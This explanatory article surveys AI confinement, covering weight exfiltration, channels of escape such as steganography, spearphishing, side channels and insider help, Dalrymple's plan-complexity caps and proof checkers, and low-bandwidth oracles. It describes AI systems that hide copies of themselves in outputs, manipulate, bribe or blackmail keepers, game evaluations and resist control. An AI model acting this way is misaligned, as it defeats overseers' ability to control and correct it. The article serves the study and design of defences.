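# Confining a powerful AI: limits on plan complexity, physical access and stored data

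## What it means to confine an AI system

AI confinement means running an AI system on computers from which it can reach the outside world only through a channel that its operators control. Inside, the system may compute without restriction, whether to answer questions, prove theorems or draw up plans, but people or trusted software decide what happens to the results. Writers also call this "boxing" or "containment", and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats all three terms as synonyms.

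The hard case is a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Most early writers on confining, or "boxing", such a system doubted that it would stay confined for long. In 2023 the AI researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple was more hopeful. He thought it would be roughly enough to keep the system's plans small, guard its hardware, make its storage erasable and use deterministic computing. Much of the disagreement is about what confinement has to prevent, which depends first on the system being confined.

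### Weights, and why a copy of them is a copy of the system

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, and the weights determine what the output contains. Training sets the weights by running the model on a great many examples. SecurityWeek, a trade publication on computer security, puts the number of weights at tens of millions, billions or even trillions. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a hard drive from an ordinary electronics shop.

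For practical purposes, a copy of the weights is a copy of the system. Whoever holds the file still needs the accompanying program and suitable computers, but the expensive training is already done. RAND, a US research organisation, similarly describes the weights as the product of the developer's large investments in data, algorithms and computing power.

The developer also cannot recall a copy. NTIA says this of models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, because people who have downloaded the file can pass it on. It adds that anyone with some skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the risks of released weights as international and irreversible. The same would hold for a copy that got out by accident or theft. Exfiltration means moving data out of a protected system without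 permission. Exfiltration of a model's own weights is the most important failure for a box to prevent, because the copy then runs outside any box.

### Why run a system before trusting it

Establishing an AI system's aims before putting it to use is possible in principle but difficult. Nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims from its weights, so testers infer them from its behaviour, and behaviour during tests is becoming a less reliable guide. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

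Testing also requires a running system. This was the original motive for Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, who first laid out the problem in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system comparable to people at most cognitive tasks. They start from the thesis of "basic AI drives", which holds that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both help with nearly any goal. A system with bad aims would therefore have reason to falsify its own tests, so the results can be trusted only if the system is confined during testing.

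The other motive for confining an AI system is to get useful work from it. A system whose aims nobody has checked might still produce a correct proof or a good engineering plan, and people can check either without trusting its source. This is a practical concern today. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* records that developers already use AI systems to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight work, and it lists verifying that these AI supervisors are trustworthy as an open research task.

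Operators who want work from an AI they have not checked can restrict it to the role of an oracle, which *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* defines as a confined AI that can only answer questions. They can also require each answer to include a proof certificate, an argument that a simple program can check to confirm that the proposed plan or program meets a written specification. Although a test can release only a verdict, getting useful work from the AI requires letting the work itself out of confinement, and more useful work tends to mean more output.

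### Ways across the boundary

In software engineering, a sandbox is an enclosed environment for running untrusted software. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines the AI version as a controlled, instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. It divides a sandbox into eight parts: the system being tested, a model of its surroundings, the boundary that encloses it, the inputs that testers control, the monitors, the means of intervening, the test records kept as evidence, and the assumptions about the remaining risk. Confinement in the narrow sense is about the boundary, which information or influence can cross outward by four routes.

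The **approved output** is the channel the keepers opened on purpose, and it is dangerous because of what an innocent-looking message might contain. One worry is steganography, the hiding of a message inside something that looks ordinary. For example, a child at summer camp might write a dutiful letter home in which the first letters of the lines spell "SWEETS". Another worry is spearphishing, deceiving a chosen person with a message made for them. Anna's friends are spearphishing her if they lure her to her surprise party with an email about a changed room for choir practice that names her choir and her conductor. Spearphishing is a form of social engineering, which means getting past a safeguard by manipulating people.

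Both tricks work only if the channel can carry enough information, so engineers measure its capacity, the most information it can carry in a given time. Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and ten bits can pick out one message from 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Plan complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the plan that a confined system hands over. An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a system, in total or per unit of time.

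A computer can leak information through its running time, power use, heat and radio noise, all of which vary with what it is computing. These traces form a side channel, from which an observer can infer something about the computation. A covert channel is any way of passing information that the designers did not intend for communication. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy credits the distinction between legitimate and covert channels to a 1973 note by the computer scientist Butler Lampson. Deterministic execution limits influence in the other direction, by making a program's result depend only on its stated inputs, so that accidents of timing or temperature do not affect it.

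**People with access.** Babcock and colleagues begin with ordinary human failings among the people who run the site. High stakes cause stress, which leads to mistakes, and an employee might release a system deliberately out of conviction. Few people need direct contact with the system, so the operators can select and train them carefully, but those few would be exposed to any persuasion the system attempted.

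A laboratory with a working prototype would attract espionage, and a thief who stole the storage hardware could bypass the approved channel. Zeroization, the rapid and deliberate erasure of stored secrets so that nobody can recover them, defends against this. The risk would remain even if the system had good aims, because an intruder may want to steal it without any encouragement from the system.

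Confining a system also means limiting the information that reaches it. Anna's friends had to know about the choir to write their email, and a confined system likewise needs to know about its keepers to deceive them and about its container to find the flaws. Babcock and colleagues therefore say that sensitive information includes researchers' personal details, books on psychology and salesmanship, and manuals for the hardware in use. They thought this kind of secrecy was more feasible than secrecy usually is in computer security, because researchers control everything the system learns from.

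Keeping an AI system ignorant of psychology, salesmanship and computing has become less realistic with language models, because developers train them on enormous bodies of text full of these subjects. NTIA counts this text in trillions of word-sized pieces. Opinions differ on how much a system could work out even if it were given little information. Babcock and colleagues compare two views. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky speculated that a superintelligent mind could learn much of how the world works from a very small amount of data, while Dileep George, a founder of the AI company Vicarious, held that knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation. They found no theory good enough to settle the question. Keeping a system ignorant of people would also prevent it from learning what they value, although the same facts would help it manipulate them.

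### From Vinge's locked house to the containment guidelines

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He was answering Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, who had argued that rules or physical confinement would let people examine a superhuman machine's results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in their house with limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. One hour for the masters is about 114 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that, over a few years of their own time, the prisoner would think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

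The analogy conveys how much more time the machine would have to think than its masters. It also assumes that the advice can be long enough to achieve its purpose, and that the masters will act on it without checking it themselves. Vinge did not quantify the "limited" access, and much of the later literature consists of attempts to do so. He objected on commercial grounds to the alternative, building rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

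In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He considered creating advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, and argued that a fully leakproof arrangement is either impossible or pointless. A system is useful to people only if it affects them. They must at least observe it, and observing it lets information out. Its keepers would also have to stop information about themselves from getting in, and the design of the simulated world would itself reveal something. Chalmers thought confinement almost certainly hopeless against a mature superintelligence. He still favored it for the early stages, because he judged a virtual world safer than a physical body and thought a period of observation would be useful.

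In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated Chalmers's problem as one of computer security. He defined the confinement problem, reviewed existing proposals and their shortcomings, and offered a protocol for safer communication with the system. He thought secure confinement was unlikely over the long term, but hoped to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

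Yampolskiy then moved from protocols to building containers, working with Babcock and Kramár. In their 2017 guidelines, they argue that an air gap, which disconnects a system from the internet, is not enough. It does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring equipment or the hardware, which the system might alter in ways that outlast a single run. A container has to protect all of these. It must also be sound, meaning that independent reviewers could eventually come to trust it after fixing a few simple bugs; general enough to suit whatever kind of AGI is developed first; and usable, because researchers who find a container obstructive will break something important to get around it.

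They divide the work into seven subproblems: modelling the threat, trading security against usability, choosing concrete mechanisms, managing sensitive information, allowing for human factors, setting tripwires (monitors that shut the system down when they detect an anomaly), and "graceful degradation". Graceful degradation means layering several dissimilar barriers so that a flaw in one does not compromise the others. They had good reason to expect flaws, since every major sandboxing product they looked at had been found to have critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years.

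The trade between security and usability led them to three grades of containment.

| Grade | When a team would accept it | Examples that Babcock and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| Light | The team expects nothing near human level and wants convenience | Firewalls, virtual machines, software sandboxes |
| Medium | The team knows it may be near human level and can bear modest extra cost | Specialised hardware, real-time outside supervision, no accumulation of knowledge about the researchers between runs |
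| Heavy | The system may be superintelligent, so only strong theoretical grounds for security will do | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, homomorphic encryption, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so the machine can run a program it cannot read. Babcock and colleagues expect that in a race between developers, anyone who adopted the heavy grade of confinement would fall behind, a drawback Vinge also saw in built-in rules. A hurried laboratory is therefore least likely to use the measures strong enough for a superintelligence.

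### A supplement to alignment

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) divides proposals for controlling a superintelligence into capability control, which limits the harm a system can do, and motivational control, which tries to make it not want to do harm. Confinement is a form of capability control, whereas alignment is the effort to give an AI system good aims. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control methods are temporary at best, and he goes further, arguing that no method can fully control advanced AI.

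Babcock and colleagues say that containment is not a long-term solution. They want it for use while developers build and test systems with two properties: learning what people value and acting on it, and helping (or at least not resisting) when people correct the system's faults. A system with both would need no container, but experience with software suggests that nobody will get both right at the first attempt. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, rates boxing as a poor solution on its own but a worthwhile extra layer, and models his many-layered version on the safety engineering of nuclear plants. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that people who question an oracle can still fall for its traps or come to depend on it, though it holds that oracles are strictly safer than general AIs.

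An advantage of confinement is that it does not depend on the AI's motives. If the confinement would hold a hostile system, its operators don't need to know whether the system is hostile. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a layer of software between an AI agent and the outside world, with a machine-checked proof that no sequence of actions by the AI, whatever its aims, can make the layer emit an event that its policy forbids. The proof covers only what passes through that layer, so faults in the operating system or the hardware need other defences. Harm done by permitted means also needs them, because a message that the policy allows will go through even if it misleads the person who reads it.

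## Dalrymple's 2023 proposal: small plans, guarded hardware, erasable storage

Dalrymple's proposal checks what a confined system sends out and also limits how much it may send, who can touch its hardware, and what data a thief could recover from it. *A list of core AI safety problems*, which he published in August 2023, pairs thirteen problems with the solutions he hoped for. Because the entry on confinement, the twelfth, is only five sentences long, much of the reasoning behind it comes from the other entries and from his longer accounts of the design.

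### What item 12 proposes

Dalrymple wants to prevent an unsafe superintelligence from working out that it is in a box and escaping by steganography and spearphishing. It would use steganography to hide a copy of itself, or part of one, in an innocent-looking plan, and spearphishing to win over a person who could help.

Dalrymple would limit and penalise the complexity of the plans that people take out of the box, to make it harder for the AI to hide a copy of itself in one. He would cap the size of plans and give longer ones lower scores, so the search favours the shorter of two plans that would both do the job. This leaves less room for anything the job doesn't need. He would also control access to the hardware so strictly that nobody is in a position to help the AI. Zeroization, which erases stored data, would make sure that people who storm the data centre leave without a copy.

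He adds deterministic execution, which he discusses under an earlier item as a defence against "input side-channels". These are outside signals that affect a computation but are not among its stated inputs. For example, a program that can measure small delays in its own execution may gain information about other activity in the building.

Dalrymple considers these measures "roughly sufficient". For a civilisation that wanted to go further, he suggests waiting until cryptographic boxing, which runs the system in encrypted form, is practical. He regards that as necessary only for people who also worry about output side channels, such as a computer's heat and radio noise. These channels are a known gap in the measures, though strict access control narrows it by keeping possible listeners away from the machines.

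The proposal also depends on the software that encloses the system. Dalrymple wants engineers to formally verify the whole computing environment before anyone trains a model large enough to cause a serious accident. This means proving mathematically that the environment does what its specification requires. As evidence that this is possible, he cites HACMS, a US military research programme that built verified software for vehicles.

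### How a plan gets out of the box

The box is one part of a larger design that Dalrymple described in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He took the name from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which divides large undertakings into roles such as planning, deciding and auditing, so that no single opaque system does everything.

People first need a mathematical description of the grid and of whatever its operation could affect. AI assistants of roughly human ability would draft much of it, and human experts would review it. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, describes it as a collection of models at different scales. For instance, it would include chemistry only where an explosion is possible.

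Some uncertainties come with sensible probabilities, such as the chance of a cold evening. Others do not, such as the chance of a kind of financial crisis that has never happened before. Economists call the latter Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple would handle it by keeping a whole set of models and requiring a plan to be safe in every one of them. If M is the set of models, π the plan and ε the highest acceptable risk, the requirement is

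P_m(catastrophe | π) ≤ ε for every model m in M.

As a commenter on the 2022 post explained, the hope is that if a plan contains hidden mischief, at least one model in the set will be accurate enough to reveal it, and the plan will fail the requirement.

Dalrymple wants to specify the absence of a catastrophe and a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water, rather than everything people value. Kolly and Segerie report that he compares this to protecting someone's hearing, since you can keep the sound below 80 decibels without understanding music.

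The task also needs limits, because almost any open-ended goal rewards a system for gaining power. A system told to make a blackout as unlikely as possible could always lower the risk a little further by controlling more of the world. Dalrymple would therefore cap the score at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98%, and give no credit for anything that happens after a fixed time.

**Searching and proving.** The powerful system then searches inside the box for a plan, here a program for controlling the grid, and must supply a proof certificate with it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) builds on the idea of a certifying algorithm, which produces enough information with its answer for a very simple program to check it. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication,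 without trusting whoever found it.

A certificate can also cover infinitely many cases. For example, one can prove that a marble rolling in a bowl will come to rest, without testing every starting point, by showing that friction reduces its energy whenever it moves. Engineers use the same kind of argument, with a Lyapunov function, to prove that a controller keeps a machine stable.

A small program inside the secured environment checks the certificate and accepts or rejects the plan. This checker must itself be proved correct, but it is small enough for people to verify by hand with a proof assistant, so there is no endless chain of checkers. AI may suggest where to look for a proof, since a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make the checker accept a false proof.

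Only accepted plans leave the confined system. The 2024 thesis calls the whole safeguard a "gatekeeper". The thesis also adds monitors that compare the real grid with the model during operation, and a more cautious backup controller that takes over if the main one can no longer pass its checks.

People audit the models and the specification, but they don't need to understand the plan. Dalrymple expects useful plans to be too complex for that, whereas scientific principles and requirements are much simpler than engineering blueprints. A plan can be too complex for people to understand and still fit under a cap on complexity. A one-megabyte plan is as long as a thick novel, and few people could check it line by line, but two terabytes of weights would be two million times as large.

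### The argument in full

Dalrymple never wrote out the joint argument step by step. With the unstated premises filled in, it runs as follows:

1. The system escapes only if a working copy of it comes to run outside the box.
2. A copy can leave in the approved output, through a flaw in the enclosing software, or with the help of someone who reaches the hardware.
3. The approved output is too small to hold a copy.
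4. The enclosing software has no flaw that would open another route.
5. Nobody whom the system could win over can reach the hardware.
6. Anyone who reaches the hardware by force finds the weights erased.
7. Therefore no working copy comes to run outside the box.

Deterministic execution, though not a separate step, makes two of the steps easier to defend because the AI learns less about the people overseeing it and the environment confining it.

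The conclusion covers only escape. A confined system could still do harm through a plan that people carry out. The proof certificate is meant to prevent that, so the complete proposal needs the checker as well as the measures in item 12.

| Measure | Route it closes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on plan complexity | A copy of the weights hidden in plans | The total staying small when many plans leave |
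| Strict control of access | Help from an insider or a deceived visitor | Few people with access, none of them open to the system's influence |
| Zeroization | Theft of the storage during a raid | Enough warning to erase, and no unguarded backup |
| Deterministic execution | Unintended information coming in | Nobody altering the hardware or the stated inputs |
| Certificate and checker | Harm done by a released plan | Models and a specification that include the harm |

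The cap on complexity does little against deception. A persuasive 200-word email takes up about a kilobyte, so any cap that allows a useful engineering plan will also allow the email. The proposal protects against such an email by having a program read the output first and by ensuring that the people who see it later cannot reach the hardware.

Keeping those two groups apart is hard because the wider design gives people several reasons to examine the system's output. Dalrymple would show people simulated consequences of plans to find out whether the specification has missed a danger. Kolly and Segerie include a stage in which people use other safety methods to examine a finished plan, because Dalrymple expected at least one of the parties involved to want this. The 2022 design also has representatives review reports before they approve a plan. All of these people could receive a message from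 the system, so none of them should be able to enter the data centre or give orders to those who can.

Guards and erasure also depend on each other. If attackers overpower the guards, erasure can prevent the theft, but the owner loses an expensive model. Erasure takes some time, so walls and guards have to hold attackers off until it finishes. A trusted employee who can switch it off can defeat it. Erasure also cannot retrieve anything that has already left, so it depends on the cap having kept earlier outputs small.

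### Persuasion after release

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected in the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems* that some catastrophes are nearly impossible to specify. His example was "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane". To rule this out, a checker would have to recognise when an argument is leading people to a wrong conclusion. Dai thought this might require a full account of human values, or of what makes philosophical reasoning correct.

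Dalrymple replied that the only argument the box would accept from a superintelligence is a proof that a certain plan satisfies a certain specification in a certain model. Such a proof contains no claims about what people ought to want. People decide that earlier, when they write the specification, with the help of AI systems no smarter than they are.

That answers the worry about arguments addressed to the checker, but a released plan might still influence people. To limit this, Dalrymple has the search score plans lower the further the world departs from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. Alone, this rule would give a system a reason to control people so that they behaved as predicted. The models therefore treat human decisions as subject to Knightian uncertainty, meaning that they have no reliable probabilities. Dalrymple expects this to make leaving people alone the best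 way to keep the departure small.

In a follow-up, a commenter asked how to define the departure. Almost any useful action has countless small effects on the future, and the rule must permit those while forbidding propaganda. Another commenter gave reasons why propaganda might be unnecessary, but conceded that they didn't directly answer the question. The rule still lacks a definition, so the checker cannot yet be relied on to recognise manipulation. Dalrymple also acknowledged that someone could deliberately remove the protection and give the system a detailed model of how people respond to language. He treats that as misuse, which he hopes to prevent through worldwide limits on computing power.

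### Whether the checking can be done

Another commenter doubted that the method could work even in principle. Checking a plan against a model requires examining the situations that could arise, and a realistic model has far too many. Grouping similar situations makes the calculation manageable, but the result then depends on how good the grouping is.

Dalrymple agreed that grouping is essential and that existing methods would not scale well, but he disagreed about what happens when they fail. A correct method can always produce a true upper limit on the risk, though the limit may be too loose to be useful. If the lowest provable limit on the chance of catastrophe is 40%, nobody releases the plan, and the failure is "a flop rather than a foom". ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, uncontrolled rise in an AI's abilities.) He put the chance of the whole approach working in time at about 30%.

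A checker that cannot find a good enough proof fails safely. A wrong model is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a valid proof about a world that differs from the real one. Dalrymple once made this criticism of similar ideas from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but later came to think that good enough models were plausible. The commenter who explained the set of models pointed out that the search makes the problem worse, because a powerful system looking for any plan that satisfies the theorem tends to exploit the theorem's weaknesses. Monitoring may reveal that reality has departed from the model, but only after the plan has started running.

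Recent evidence suggests that proving that a system meets a specification is getting easier more quickly than writing the specification. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify neural networks with about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist, using AI agents on consumer subscriptions, built and verified a complete computer system in five weeks, from the application down to the chip design. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), AI coding agents could make formal verification practical on a large scale.

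Software and chips are easier to verify, though, because engineers can state exactly what they should do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents and finds that the main obstacle is specifying what the agent should do. When AI translates ordinary language into formal requirements, the result usually has the right form but often the wrong meaning, so a proof based on it can give false assurance. Of the approaches surveyed, only monitoring during operation is used in production, and it checks only one or a few steps ahead.

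### The theorem that harm is undecidable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) raise a more basic objection, from the theory of computation, in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They argue that no program can contain a superintelligence, however good the program's models are. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always gives a correct answer about whether running any program R on any input D will harm people.

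Their proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Take any program T and input I, where T is isolated and cannot hurt anyone.
2. Build a new program that runs T on I and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
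3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. A procedure that always answered the question about harm would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is correct, but it rules out only a procedure that gets every case right. Dalrymple's checker tests whether the certificate accompanying a plan is a valid proof, which takes a finite number of steps. If the certificate fails, the checker keeps the plan in the box without deciding whether it is harmful, so it can reject safe plans.

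The halting problem shows why this works. If a checker accepts only programs without loops or any other way of repeating a step, every program it accepts will stop, because each instruction runs at most once. It also rejects many programs that contain loops but would have stopped. Logicians call such a checker sound, because it never accepts a bad program, but incomplete, because it rejects some good ones. Alfonseca and colleagues show that no checker for harm can be both sound and complete. Confinement needs only soundness. Their definition of containment also requires the strategy to allow everything harmless, so it excludes Dalrymple's design.

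They did consider formal verification but dismissed it, arguing that it works only for restricted kinds of programs, whereas a superintelligence can run any program, has powerful sensors and takes the state of the world as its input. This objection would be decisive if the checker had to examine the superintelligence, but in Dalrymple's design it examines the plan, and the designers can require plans of a kind they know how to check.

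Their remaining point is that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change may not have such restricted solutions. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) strengthens this point by proving that every sound verifier has a limit, which it reaches when a case contains more information than its formal system can handle. More computing power cannot remove this limit. Both results reduce the box's usefulness but not its safety. It is uncertain how much useful work would remain, but in Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), a podcast interview, Dalrymple estimates that tasks with provably safe solutions could eventually account for 5 to 12% of GDP.

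### What became of the programme

Dalrymple got the chance to develop the design at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began under his direction in 2024. The plan was to build tools for writing models and checking proofs, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the result in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials.

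In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple also answered the objection that developers who confined their systems would lose to those who did not. He argued that rival powers would have good reason to follow the safe route together if scientists agreed that it would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. Kolly and Segerie had already named this competitive problem as a weakness, since the major laboratories might have to stop developing larger models for a year or more.

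In November 2025 Dalrymple changed the programme. He had been about to choose an organisation to train the specialised AI systems, but thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA cancelled the training work and moved its £18 million to the tools for modelling and proof. Under the 2024 thesis, the cancelled work had required a secure environment to keep model weights from leaking.

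ARIA then dropped the planned second round of demonstrations in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The agency says on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that events had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. If such AI is openly available, confining one system does nothing about equally capable systems that other people run unconfined.

Dalrymple handed the programme to Nora Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years, and became its technical adviser. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. It keeps the original division of labour, in which AI does the hard work of finding proofs,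 a small trusted program checks them, and people audit the specifications. Ammann expects these audits to matter more as proofs become easier to produce, because the remaining errors will be in the specifications and assumptions.

In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple still compares unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they build a suitable vessel around it. He no longer expects the world to agree to use such a vessel, largely because China is trying to make its own advanced chips. He now expects some AI systems to escape human control and hopes that well-behaved ones will form a defensive coalition, using proofs to establish trust with each other. His estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen from over 70% in 2022 to below 5%, mainly because he thinks recent models have become wiser.

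## Systems that may give only short answers

Several earlier writers also proposed limiting a confined system's output, and most of them set far tighter limits than Dalrymple. They would let the system only choose from a list, or even give only a single "yes" or "no", in the hope that such answers would be too short to contain anything dangerous.

### Measuring an answer

If a system must choose one of N permitted answers, its choice carries at most log₂ N bits. This is the number of times you must halve the list to get down to a single answer. The limit is 3 bits for eight answers and just under 10 bits for 1,000.

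The measure depends on how many answers the keepers permit, not on how long each answer is. If a system may reply only with "no" or the full text of *War and Peace*, its reply carries one bit, because the keepers already have the book.

Repeated answers add up. Ten questions with 1,000 permitted answers each allow 1,000¹⁰ different sequences of replies, which carry about 100 bits.

### Oracles with a fixed list of answers

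An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling one and concluded that even an AI with this narrow role is hard to control. An oracle could influence its readers by pretending to be benevolent, by bribing or blackmailing them, or by giving answers whose consequences eventually led to its release.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, present a small mathematical model of the problem. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, values escape above any other reward, and has at least one possible output that would free it. An oracle with unrestricted output will choose an output that frees it. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" has to choose from a list that excludes such outputs.

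It is hard to draw up a list of permitted answers without knowing which answers are dangerous. A list containing only "yes" and "no" is very unlikely to include a dangerous one. For longer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the size of the smallest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. They give no method for this, and they accept that keepers who are unsure may need a much shorter list than they would like.

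A list and a reward can take the place of a question. Suppose the list L contains 1,000 companies, and the keepers want to know whose shares will do best next week. They wait a week, rank the companies and pay the oracle a reward of

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it chose. The best company earns it 1, the worst earns it 0, and the hundredth earns it about 0.9.

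The method also works for questions of judgement. To find a promising research project, the keepers can fund one project picked by the oracle and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out.

A prediction about shares may come true only because investors believe it. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answer may well choose words that make the answer come true. A fixed list of answers removes that freedom, but naming a company can still move its share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the best after people have heard it.

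Safe answers can also combine into an unsafe one. Suppose the keepers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, or 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can check the first half separately, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If they can check only the whole answer, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message, because some of the 1,024 combinations may be unsafe even if all 32 possible halves are safe.

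A single oracle that answers many questions poses the same danger, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require it to care only about the reward for its next answer. This requirement restricts the oracle's motives, which a cap on its answers was supposed to make irrelevant. One answer from a harmless list is safe whatever the oracle wants, but a long series is safe only if the oracle does not plan ahead or if the keepers also limit its total output.

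Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, relies entirely on incentives and needs no limit on answer length. On a few random occasions, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On every other occasion, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward, so it has no reason to manipulate them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Whenever people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company due to earn 6 earned 7.8 if the network had predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero in the unseen cases but not in the others, because it was predicting what each company would earn if nobody saw the prediction. The design also fails if the oracle pursues a goal other than its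 reward, whereas a short list of allowed answers would still limit what it could send.

### Drexler's small learner

Keepers can also limit the size of the AI system itself, as Drexler (2015) proposed in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. MDL stands for minimum description length, here meaning the fewest bits that can describe a system able to do a given job. Drexler imagines an AI that can already build better AIs. Its developers instead ask it to make the smallest system that can still learn.

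The tests measure how well the small system performs after it has been taught, so it doesn't need to contain anything that people can teach it later. It could leave out vocabulary, for example, which takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach. The system could not guess the missing words, since logic and mathematics don't determine whether the people around it speak Chinese or English. Plans aimed at the outside world would also disappear, without anyone having to find or understand them, because they depend on facts that a general learner doesn't need.

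The developers then teach each copy of the small learner one narrow subject, such as circuit design, and record everything they teach. They restart each copy from the same saved state before every task, so it cannot carry knowledge from one task to the next.

Drexler sketches an engineering service made of such specialists. One discusses requirements with the customer, and others write a formal specification, generate designs and test them in simulation. The specialists exchange their work in fixed formats, such as equations and engineering specifications. Good designs go into a catalogue in a standard compact form, which reduces the information they contain and usually makes them easier to reuse.

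Unlike the low-bandwidth oracle, which controls what the system can send, this approach controls what it knows. Its main weakness is that the system may infer what it was not given, and Drexler admits that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could work out from a sample of everyday knowledge. He also says that the techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because a combination of narrow specialists could have unrestricted abilities. Separating learning ability from knowledge would also be harder now than in 2015, when he could argue that machine learning already did this. Today's language models acquire much of both from the same text.

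### An oracle that reports only whether a theorem has a proof

The tightest useful limit on an AI's answers is one bit. A person writes down a mathematical statement, the confined AI searches for a proof, and a small program checks the result and releases only its verdict. The forum post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* notes that Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this a ZF-provability oracle. "ZF" refers to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics. In the strictest version, the operators destroy the checker with thermite after it gives its verdict.

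As with Dalrymple's checker, the AI can only supply a valid proof or fail to supply one. By withholding proofs, it could still steer its keepers towards other questions and eventually towards a plan that suited it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* treats this as a potentially fatal obstacle. One remedy is to decide in advance which question will follow each possible answer, but then the keepers cannot change direction when they learn something unexpected.

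The timing of an answer can carry information too. An AI that can deliver its proof in any minute of an hour has 60 ways to produce a "yes", which adds almost 6 bits. The keepers can remove those bits by releasing every verdict at a fixed time and treating a late proof as no proof.

Mathematicians who work with AI already rely on proof checkers, although they also see the proofs. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a 2026 course, calls the checker "the sole referee". But people still have to judge whether the statement being proved means what its author intended, as they do with Dalrymple's specifications.

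A commenter on *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* objected that knowing a design exists is not much use without the design itself. The reply was that enough yes-or-no answers can produce the design. The keepers first ask whether any valid design is shorter than 1,000 bits, then 500 or 750, and so on until they know the shortest possible length. They then ask whether a valid design of that length begins with a 0, and work out each remaining bit the same way. The result is the shortest valid design or, if several are equally short, the first in dictionary order. Only one design fits that description, so the AI cannot choose its contents.

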